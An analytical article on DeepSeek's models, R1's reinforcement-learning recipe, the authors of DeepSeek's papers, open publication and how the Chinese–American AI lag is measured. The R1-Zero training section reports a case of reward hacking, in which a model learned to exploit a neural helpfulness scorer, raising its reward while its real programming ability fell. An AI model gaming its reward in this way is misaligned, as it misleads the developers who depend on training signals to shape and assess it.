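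The other is Muon, an optimizer, which is the rule that decides how to change the weights after each batch. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, and his collaborators published it in 2024. The usual rule, AdamW, adjusts the size of the change for each weight separately. Muon treats the change to a whole matrix as one object, which mathematicians can write as

M = UΣV<sup>T</sup>

where Σ contains the strength of the change in each direction. Muon replaces M with approximately UV<sup>T</sup>, so that the change is equally strong in all directions and a few dominant ones can't crowd out the rest. Jordan had shown that it worked on small models. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, adapted it to large ones by shrinking the weights slightly at each step and rescaling the changes. Moonshot also limited attention scores that grew too large. V4 uses the shrinking and the rescaling,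 but DeepSeek found that its own attention design made the limit unnecessary. It credits Muon with faster and more stable training without giving a number for the saving.

A third Chinese contribution concerns the last stage of training. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes how Z.ai, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University, trained separate specialist models for reasoning, coding and tool use and then merged them into one. DeepSeek built V4 in a similar way.

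DeepSeek described the next step in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026). The upper 20 of the model's 40 layers take their long-range keys and values from the output of the 20th layer. Most of a user's input therefore needs to pass through only half of the layers, which nearly halves the computation needed to read it. DeepSeek names YOCO, a 2024 design from Microsoft and Tsinghua researchers, as the inspiration. Several layers also share one cache, which uses 4-bit numbers. The long-range memory takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needs, 1/79 of what V3 needed and 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model needed.

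The savings in training are smaller. At six operations per active weight per token, V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a quarter less than V3, and in DeepSeek's own tests it beat V3.2 on most benchmarks before the final training stages. At the same stage, V4.1-Flash roughly matched V4-Pro with about 4.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, against 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> for Pro. These estimates are rough because they leave out the comparisons between tokens. DeepSeek also attributes part of the progress to better training data rather than the architecture.

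### Who else uses these methods?

Claims that Western labs adopted DeepSeek's methods are stronger than the evidence for them. In a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong writes that Chinese labs developed advances that "are now industry standards". Her main examples are mixture-of-experts, which she says R1 popularized in open models but did not introduce, and step-by-step reasoning. These examples show that DeepSeek influenced which methods other labs chose, but they don't show that those labs adopted a Chinese invention.

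Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that researchers at American companies often work with Chinese open models in their papers, while American patents hardly mention these models. But a company can use Qwen or DeepSeek without copying any of their design into its own models.

The leading American labs publish little about their architectures, so outsiders can't tell whether they adopted latent attention, prefer something else or had an equivalent before DeepSeek did. What DeepSeek took from American research is much easier to trace, because DeepSeek cites it. V4 uses two small techniques that DeepSeek credits partly or wholly to a 2025 publication by OpenAI. One lets an attention head put almost no weight on any token, and the other caps extreme values that had disrupted training. V4's first layers select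 experts by a fixed rule that Facebook researchers proposed in 2021.

Most of the techniques can be traced to earlier public papers, and DeepSeek published its own additions in enough detail for others to check and reuse. Its citations don't rule out that it also learned from leaks. The techniques also fit a wider shift in Chinese research towards compression and cheaper ways of running models, which Jin and colleagues found after the American export controls of 2022. They don't claim to show that the controls caused the shift.

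DeepSeek has been more inventive than *Situational Awareness* gave Chinese labs credit for. Latent attention and V4's compressed attention are substantial designs, and neither is a copy of an American model with a few lines changed. This is also close to AI 2027's assumption that a Chinese lab would do impressive work with limited compute.

### Lower cost or a higher frontier?

Most of these techniques aim to cut costs without reducing quality. DeepSeek adopted 8-bit training because the loss hardly changed, and latent attention because it performed about as well as standard attention. The changes meant to improve quality, such as the new balancing method, raised scores by a few points on some tests.

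DeepSeek doesn't claim to have advanced the frontier overall. In *DeepSeek-V4*, it estimates that V4-Pro trails the best closed models in reasoning by about three to six months. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, it claims parity on standard tests of tool use but admits a gap on image tasks and on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. Its strongest claim to a lead is in handling very long texts, the focus of most of its architectural work. It reports that V4-Pro beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic benchmarks with a million tokens of context.

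Still, a lower running cost can lead to better models. Reinforcement learning requires a model to produce huge numbers of attempts, and Zhao and colleagues describe the speed of producing them as a critical bottleneck. A lab that halves the computation per attempt can make twice as many with the same chips. American labs can also use any method that DeepSeek publishes, and they have more chips to use it on.

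## Did DeepSeek find the method behind reasoning models by itself?

DeepSeek cut its costs mostly by building on published work, but for R1 it needed a method that OpenAI had kept secret. When OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, it said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning but didn't explain how. It also hid the model's reasoning steps, whereas R1 shows its own in full, as the article *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* points out. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after the preview, with open weights and a description of its training.

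The one-month gap between o1 and R1 is measured from the version of o1 dated 17 December. The four-month gap is a better guide to how long DeepSeek needed to work out the method, though even that may be too long. DeepSeek used an internal R1-series model to help tune V3, so it had a working reasoning model before V3 came out in late December.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that China would get stuck without certain secrets, including reinforcement learning. R1 is therefore the best single test of whether a Chinese lab can find such a method without stealing it.

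### How R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, starting from V3-Base, which is V3 before its final tuning. Labs usually show a model many example answers before they begin reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped the examples, because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could find by trial and error. *DeepSeek-R1* describes each training step:

1. The system takes 32 questions and puts each into a short template, which asks the model to reason first and then answer.
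2. The model writes 16 attempts at each question, 512 in total.
3. A program checks the attempts. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does keeping to the format. Nothing grades the reasoning itself.
4. The training algorithm changes the weights so that the better attempts at each question become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

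DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The questions came from mathematics, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily check them.

DeepSeek also decided against using a second neural network to score the reasoning tasks, since a model in training can learn to exploit that network's errors. This happened when DeepSeek used one to score helpfulness. The model's reward kept rising while its results in competition programming got worse.

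### How GRPO works

The algorithm in the fourth step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from February 2024, seven months before the o1 preview. GRPO scores each attempt against the others at the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes four attempts, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Each reward differs from the mean by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the first and last attempts more likely and the other two less likely.

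A correct attempt gets a larger advantage when correct attempts are rare. If only one of 16 attempts is right, its advantage is about +3.9, while each wrong attempt gets about −0.26. If all the attempts are right or all are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

For each attempt, the algorithm tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD

Here A is the advantage, and ρ is the attempt's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip function keeps ρ within limits, so that a single update can't gain much by changing the model drastically. In the first round of reinforcement learning for R1, DeepSeek made these limits very wide by setting ε to 10, so they applied only when a good attempt had become more than 11 times as likely. D measures how much the model differs from an earlier copy of itself,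 and β sets the penalty for that difference. DeepSeek used a small β of 0.001 and replaced the earlier copy every 400 steps, so the model could change a great deal over the run.

GRPO is a simpler version of PPO, an algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. PPO normally trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. This takes a lot of memory and computation. The reward is also hard to predict when the reasoning is long, because the first model may later correct what it has written.

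DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on competition mathematics, using a model with 16 billion weights. PPO did much worse than GRPO with its usual settings but came close after careful tuning. GRPO therefore made training cheaper and easier, but it was probably not necessary, and OpenAI could have trained o1 without anything like it.

### What R1-Zero gained

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each problem. Its accuracy on the hardest of five levels in MATH, another set of competition problems, rose from about 55% to 90%.

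The answers also grew longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Words that suggest checking or doubt, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was almost absent early on and became common after about step 8,000. DeepSeek describes this as an "aha moment". But at step 8,200 it raised the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it reports that both length and accuracy jumped at that point. Some of the change may be due to the higher limit.

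### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer. DeepSeek did not continue training it to make R1. It went back to V3-Base and used R1-Zero as a source of examples:

1. R1-Zero answered thousands of questions several times. DeepSeek kept readable answers with correct results, and people rewrote some of them in a conversational style. Language models, including V3, rewrote more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then trained V3-Base on these starter examples.
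2. A first round of reinforcement learning used GRPO again, with an extra reward for staying in one language. This reward slightly lowered performance, but it made the reasoning easier to follow.
3. DeepSeek collected good answers from the resulting model, added material on writing and other general tasks, and trained on the combined set of about 800,000 examples.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning, 1,700 steps long, combined checkable questions with general requests. DeepSeek used neural judges of helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 steps, to limit the exploitation it had seen before.

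The table shows DeepSeek's scores for R1-Zero and for R1 after each of these stages.

| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics, %) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (programming, rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
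| IF-Eval (following instructions, %) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, %) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1 is much better than R1-Zero at programming and following instructions, but hardly better at AIME and worse at the science questions. R1-Zero could already do most of R1's mathematical reasoning. R1-Zero is also a better test of whether DeepSeek found the method by itself, because its reinforcement learning used no example answers that DeepSeek could have taken from another company.

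### What DeepSeek had before o1

*DeepSeekMath* is good evidence that DeepSeek was working in this direction on its own. The model in that paper had only 7 billion weights, yet it scored 51.7% on MATH, close to GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), GRPO already worked with rule-based rewards in *DeepSeekMath*. The work also has a direct link to R1 through Junxiao Song, who proposed GRPO, introduced rule-based rewards for mathematics at DeepSeek, and is one of R1's core contributors.

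But the earlier paper contains only part of the discovery. The survey attributes the model's score partly to 120 billion tokens of mathematical text carefully selected from the web, so reinforcement learning explains only part of it. DeepSeek also applied GRPO to a model that had already learned from example answers. It later showed with R1-Zero that a much larger model could develop long reasoning without such examples.

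Other labs have since tried to reproduce R1. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*. He said in a *Nature* news article that these attempts suggest DeepSeek's recipe is probably good enough to work without OpenAI's reasoning examples. This makes DeepSeek's account of the training more credible, but it can't show how DeepSeek arrived at the recipe.

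### What o1 gave away

OpenAI had also helped its competitors just by releasing o1, which showed them that large-scale reinforcement learning could produce a much better reasoner. They no longer had to risk their own compute to find out. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab's breakthrough convinces others that the goal is worth pursuing. Its example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months, with limited public information.

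Several labs released reasoning models within months of o1. DeepSeek's speed would be stronger evidence of independent discovery if it had been the only one. The similar timing means that o1 prompted the labs' work, the field was ready for the idea, or both.

DeepSeek certainly had o1 as its target. In the original preprint of *DeepSeek-R1*, it wrote that no earlier public method had matched o1's general reasoning. Four months was also enough time to do the work after seeing the o1 preview, since the final reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 took less than 12 days of computing. Finding a method that works takes longer than the final run, but o1 probably shortened that search. Most likely, DeepSeek already had GRPO and some experience with checkable rewards, and seeing o1 convinced it to use them on its largest model.

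This still counts against Aschenbrenner's view that Chinese labs are good at engineering but not very inventive. DeepSeek had to work out the method on its own, even if OpenAI had shown that one existed.

### OpenAI's answers in the training data

A different objection is that R1 owed its abilities to OpenAI's models. In January 2025, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. The question came up again during *Nature*'s review of the paper, and DeepSeek responded to the referees' comments by adding details about the kinds of data it had used. It told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from the web, including any AI-written text there.

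According to the supplement to the paper by Guo and colleagues, V3-Base was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no text generated for the purpose. Some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so the model may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. DeepSeek also denied intentionally adding OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of this training.

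Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the denial as convincing as a publication could make it. Tunstall said he couldn't be completely sure. Outsiders can't check, because DeepSeek has not published the training data. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies large AI models, gives the company zero for disclosing how it acquires data. The replications don't settle the question either, because most other labs' base models also learned from a web that contains OpenAI's answers.

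Three facts limit how much such answers could explain:

- DeepSeek gives July 2024 as the cutoff for V3-Base's knowledge, two months before the o1 preview. If that is right, any OpenAI answers in the data came from older models.
- Those models were poor at this kind of task. In DeepSeek's tests, GPT-4o scored 9.3% on AIME 2024, less than R1-Zero's 15.6% at the start of its training. Imitating GPT-4o's answers would not have been enough to reach 77.9%.
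- R1 also did well on problems too new to be in its data. On AIME 2025, it solved 11.3 of 15 problems on average, against 12.0 for o1 and 2.0 for GPT-4o.

OpenAI's models may still have made a smaller contribution, if their worked solutions made V3-Base better at producing first attempts for reinforcement learning to build on. The evidence that DeepSeek worked independently is also weaker for R1 than for R1-Zero, because R1 learned from hundreds of thousands of examples that outsiders can't inspect.

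### How much did reinforcement learning add?

Some researchers doubt that a model learns much that is new from reinforcement learning. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues that reinforcement learning works only if the base model already guesses well. This follows from GRPO, in which a model learns nothing from a group of 16 wrong answers.

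The rise on AIME from 15.6% to 77.9% may therefore overstate what R1-Zero learned. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, it has about a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. Training could raise the score a lot just by making the model reliably give answers it used to find occasionally. We can't tell this apart from a new ability using an average score alone. The increase in words that express checking and doubt is also ambiguous, because the model already used some of them when training began.

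DeepSeek partly agrees. It writes that the base model had seen a lot of mathematical reasoning and code and could already produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning picked out the good ones. In its view, the key ingredients are hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute for training.

If this is right, most of the work behind a reasoning model goes into the base model. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took less than 4% of the chip-hours V3 had needed. Any lab with a base model as good as V3 would be able to add reasoning fairly quickly once it knew the approach worked, so OpenAI could not have protected its lead for long by keeping the method secret. This argument applies less well to tasks such as writing or long research projects, where a program can't easily check the result. DeepSeek describes reinforcement learning for such tasks as an unsolved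 problem.

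## Who built these models, and why do Chinese labs publish them?

DeepSeek lists the people who worked on a model as authors on the paper describing it, so outsiders can look up their careers. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) does this for the researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers. It uses OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research that records the institutions authors name on their publications. The Hoover Institution, the Stanford think tank where Zegart works, published an update in June 2026 that adds the V3.2 and V4 papers.

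| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Of the 49 people with American ties in the first study, 31 had spent only one year in the United States and nine had spent five years or more. The author list for V3 includes 30 people who labelled data and 17 who worked on business and compliance, as well as researchers.

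Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* claims that DeepSeek's whole team was educated in China. This may be true of R1's core contributors, since The Economist found that none of them held a foreign degree. Zegart and Johnston link two of them to Carnegie Mellon and the University of Michigan, but a researcher can spend a year at a university without taking a degree there.

The share with American ties is probably too high. The American institutions in the first study include a cancer centre, a children's hospital, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, and a maker of fuel cells, all unlikely places for DeepSeek's staff to have worked. The study also lists Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as having moved back and forth between China and the United States. The most likely explanation is that OpenAlex merged some authors with other people of the same name. If so, more than 55% of DeepSeek's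 authors may have worked only in China.

Such errors would also inflate the authors' publication records, which Zegart and Johnston use to argue that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than the press assumed. Even on their figures, the median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, compared with 338 for the median author on OpenAI's o1 report. DeepSeek's median is higher, at 501, only when the 31 people who contributed to all five papers are compared with OpenAI's whole list.

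### Do Chinese researchers return from America?

Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States trains Chinese researchers and then loses them, but they can't establish this from their data. They started with the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers, so they mostly missed Chinese researchers who stayed in the United States and worked for American companies.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 researchers with Chinese undergraduate degrees who were working at American institutions in 2019 and had a paper at that year's NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to Chinese ones. But the few who return can matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot in 2023.

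The larger change is that fewer Chinese students leave in the first place. Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, covers 10,280 authors from NeurIPS 2025, about 40% of the total. The share working in China rose from 27% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, while the American share fell from 46% to 34%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Of the authors with Chinese undergraduate degrees, 69% now work in China, up from 57%. The United States keeps about 90% of the authors it educates, but it educates far fewer than China does. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* lists 1,369 educated in the United States and 5,903 in China.

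In its own count of 600 randomly chosen papers from the same conference, The Economist found a slightly smaller lead for China, 37% to 32%. Both counts probably overstate China's strength. Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, as The Economist points out, while many of the best American researchers work at labs that publish little. Ma and Yang also could trace only people with up-to-date online profiles.

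These counts are weak evidence about the lag, because most NeurIPS authors don't build frontier models. AI Futures Project also expects extra researchers to help only slightly when chips are scarce. China's numbers at NeurIPS overtook America's between 2022 and 2025, but its best labs were still behind in 2025, which is at least consistent with that view.

### What domestic training shows

DeepSeek's staff show that a lab can build a model close to the frontier without relying on American universities to train its people. American visa rules can therefore do little to hold such a lab back, and may even help it if they discourage Chinese students from leaving. American institutions also depend on researchers educated in China. About 35% of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a Chinese undergraduate degree, as many as had an American one.

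The ideas behind the models may still come from abroad, since someone who has never left Beijing can read Google's papers and try OpenAI's products. Even the decision to build language models may have come from abroad. AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, cites a source in China who said that Liang's company had looked at nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design, and would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in 2022.

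DeepSeek is also not typical of Chinese labs. In February 2025, ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind who had worked on Gemini, to run its model division, Seed. Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI in December 2025 and later put him in charge of all its foundation models. VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI* describes both moves. Such hires are an ordinary form of spillover. They bring knowledge of what worked and failed inside the leading American labs, which nobody could get from published papers.

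### Pay and turnover

Chinese labs now pay their best people a great deal. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) relays recruiters' claims that core specialists with three to five years' experience at ByteDance, DeepSeek or Moonshot routinely get at least 10 million yuan a year ($1.4 million) in cash and shares, and that a rival would need to offer 20 million to interest a senior DeepSeek researcher. Recruiters have reasons to exaggerate pay, and some of the larger sums are doubtful. Chinese media reported that Guo Daya, a leading author of R1, had moved to ByteDance for as much as 100 million yuan a year. A vice-president at ByteDance's Douyin denied the sum, and the move remained unconfirmed, according to *В Китае усилилась конкуренция за специалистов в сфере ИИ* (Воробьева, 2026).

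It is hard to say how this compares with American pay. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) cites an interview in which Ma said he thinks Chinese pay has come fairly close to Silicon Valley's. This is one expert's impression, but if he is right, money is no longer a strong reason for a Chinese researcher to move to California.

Retention differs more between Chinese companies than one would guess from the national figures. Nearly 70 technical staff left ByteDance's Seed in a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, left to start his own company. Recruiters describe DeepSeek and Moonshot as much more stable. The Hoover update supports this for DeepSeek, since 31 people are credited on all seven of the DeepSeek papers it covers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

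Engineers who change employers within China take their methods with them, so high turnover hurts one lab and helps another. The Chinese government worries more about methods leaving the country. Semafor's *China’s AI talent war heats up* reports that the government restricts foreign travel by AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek. These restrictions could make those companies less attractive to work for.

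### What DeepSeek publishes and why

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. It also expressly allowed others to train their own models on R1's outputs. The leading American labs forbid this with their models' outputs. V3's original licence was stricter and, for example, banned military use. DeepSeek also publishes technical reports, and in February 2025 it released some of the code it uses to run its chips efficiently, including programs for latent attention, 8-bit arithmetic and exchanging data between a model's experts.

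Liang explained why DeepSeek publishes its models in an interview with the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024, half a year before R1. He thought that keeping a model closed protects a company only for a while, and that OpenAI's secrecy would not stop others from catching up. He saw a team that has learned how to innovate as the lasting advantage, and DeepSeek doesn't lose this by publishing. He called openness more a matter of culture than of business, and said it helps attract engineers because they are proud when others build on their work.

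He also argued that Chinese companies, which had long profited from inventions made elsewhere, should start contributing. AI Under Heaven quotes him warning that China "will forever be a follower" if it does not close the gap between originality and imitation.

Liang could act on these views more easily than most founders because his hedge fund paid for DeepSeek. Openness also had practical advantages for a company little known outside China. Foreign customers who would hesitate to send their data to a Chinese server can download the model and run it themselves.

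Commercial motives are clearer at the other labs. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a congressional committee that many Chinese companies put adoption first, while closed models earn American companies far more money directly. Chinese users are less willing to pay for software, as Luong notes, so a Chinese lab gives up less income when it publishes a model. Alibaba can also earn money by selling the cloud computing that people use to run Qwen. The state encourages openness too, because it wants AI to spread through industry. Luong leaves open whether Chinese labs chose this strategy freely or adopted it because they lacked the chips to compete any other way.

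Alibaba was already publishing Qwen models before R1, but DeepSeek's success made openness look like a winning strategy. Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai have since released strong open-weight models. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb was using Qwen for customer service.

The largest companies have published their models less consistently. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, its biggest model of 2025, only as an online service while it published smaller ones, and ByteDance did the same with its main Doubao models. This would make sense if labs publish models mainly to win users, because a lab that already has users, or a model good enough to charge for, has less reason to give its models away.

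### Does openness shorten the lag?

Openness lets Chinese labs build on each other's work. Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, and DeepSeek's V4 uses methods that Moonshot had adapted. DeepSeek also trained versions of Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and released the six resulting small models along with R1. Sharing saves each lab the compute it would have spent finding the same methods by trial and error, which matters most where chips are scarce. In AI 2027, Chinese labs share their work like this only after the government nationalizes AI research. In reality, they already share many of their ideas voluntarily, though not their chips.

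But American labs can read the same papers. Suppose they have five times as much compute as Chinese labs, and DeepSeek finds a method that halves the compute needed for a given result. If only Chinese labs used it, the effective American advantage would fall to 2.5 times. Once American labs adopt it too, the advantage returns to five times. American labs publish much less, so on this reasoning China would gain more if its labs shared their methods only with each other.

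American labs may already have had equivalent methods, which would weaken this argument. In that case, China loses nothing by publishing, and its weaker labs still benefit. Chinese labs also may not be able to share methods among themselves and keep them from everyone else, because engineers often change jobs.

The weights matter less here than the papers, since a frontier lab has little use for a model weaker than its own, and most of the Americans who build on Qwen or Kimi are start-ups and other businesses looking for something cheap. Luong argues that wide use will strengthen Chinese AI over time, because users improve the models and factories that run them produce valuable data. That may well happen in manufacturing, but the benefit for frontier models is less certain, since a developer doesn't automatically learn from a copy that runs on someone else's computer. American companies are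 in a better position to learn from use because their customers send every request to the companies' servers.

### Is imitation still the safer bet?

AI Under Heaven accepts that Chinese labs lead in efficiency research, but argues that they mostly use it to build their own versions of American products. Chinese equivalents appear about four to six months after OpenAI or Anthropic releases something new. AI Under Heaven attributes this to incentives, since a lab with few chips and many competitors takes less risk by letting someone else try an idea first, and copying is the quickest way to get a product out. It compares this to the Soviet Union, whose engineers had orders to copy American chips exactly and so always stayed a generation behind.

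Some Chinese AI leaders share this worry. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, reportedly cited it as a reason for banning distillation of other companies' models, since copying can help a lab catch up but is unlikely to put it ahead. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, thinks Chinese breakthroughs have made models more efficient without changing their underlying principles, and wants Chinese researchers to work on raising the limit of what models can do.

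The Soviet comparison goes too far. Soviet engineers copied a finished object, while DeepSeek had to work out how to train a reasoning model. Chan similarly argues that distillation can't fully explain China's progress. One reader of the newsletter also objected that following closely saves money and can lead to overtaking, as it did for Chinese solar cell makers.

Still, the critics have a good case about incentives, because even a talented Chinese lab has reason to follow others. It has few chips to spare for failed experiments, so it makes sense to use them on ideas that have already worked elsewhere. Labs that do this can get within months of the frontier but will rarely pass it, and if American labs slowed down, the Chinese ones would have fewer new results to follow. The newsletter therefore argues that America could slow its research and would probably keep its lead. Relying on that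 is risky, because Chinese labs might turn to original work once they had less to copy.

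## How is the lag measured, and why do estimates run from three months to ten?

Most people who compare Chinese and American models find the Chinese ones some months behind, but their estimates differ by a factor of three. In October 2025, Epoch AI calculated that open-weight models had trailed the best models by three months on average. In *How far behind are open models* (2026), Håvard Tveit Ihle estimated a lag of eight to ten months on tests whose questions are not public. The estimates differ largely because people chose different tests and rules for what counts as catching up.

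### Lag, forward-looking lag and score gap

The ordinary lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level, so anyone with dated test scores can estimate it. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will still need to reach today's frontier. It matters more in a race, but nobody can measure it until the follower gets there. It is longer than the ordinary lag if the leader is pulling away.

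The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about five months behind the frontier in July 2026. But scaling01 did not expect Chinese models to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until about 11 months after its April release to selected organisations.

A score gap is the difference in points between two models on the same day. It is hard to convert into a lag because companies release models in steps, so usually no frontier model ever had exactly the follower's score. Researchers can date the lag from the frontier model just above or just below the follower, or fit a smooth line through the scores of all the frontier models. For K3, the neighbouring models give 4.4 and 5.3 months and the fitted lines give 6.1, so the choice of method alone can change the estimate by more than a month.

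### Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who answered different exam questions. The ECI predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI chooses the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores together.

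With this index, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. For each day, it took the best Chinese model available and found the last day on which the best American model was at most one point ahead of it. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

Under this rule, the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. In mid-December 2025, the best Chinese models in the data scored about 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, so the lag had reached eight months. Measuring the lag only on days when a strong Chinese model comes out gives a lower number than averaging over all days.

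The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI scored DeepSeek-V3.2 at 144.6, with a margin of error from 141.0 to 147.2. It calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that margin represents more than five months of progress. The average lag over several years is more reliable than the lag of any one model.

### One model, several answers

Several people measured the lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro, from late April 2026, and their estimates show how much the method matters. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek estimated a lag of three to six months on reasoning tests, where V4 Pro did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro and slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models it beat were four to five months old and the ones that beat it were about two months old, so DeepSeek's estimate was cautious given its own results. On tasks that require tools, DeepSeek's internal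 tests placed V4 Pro near Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a lag of about eight months. In its tests, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, from August 2025. CAISI also used item response theory, in a simpler form that treats each task separately:

probability of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

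where θ is the model's capability and δ the task's difficulty. CAISI fitted this to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and then drew trend lines through the best American and the best Chinese models. On its scale, 200 more points mean three times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro has 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 has 999 and GPT-5.5 has 1,260. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 therefore has a 75% chance. GPT-5.5's odds are 3<sup>460/200</sup> ≈ 12.5 times as high, which gives it a 93% chance.

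CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract puzzles | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 74 | 79 | 81 |
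| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research problems | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |

V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 in mathematics and on FrontierScience, and is one point behind on GPQA. Most of the lag comes from the first three tests, none of which DeepSeek included in its report. V4 Pro did about as well as the American models on many of the tasks DeepSeek did test, which included competition programming, mathematics, factual knowledge and web search. On DeepSeek's own test based on the Codeforces programming contests, V4 Pro scored a rating of 3,206, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 3,168.

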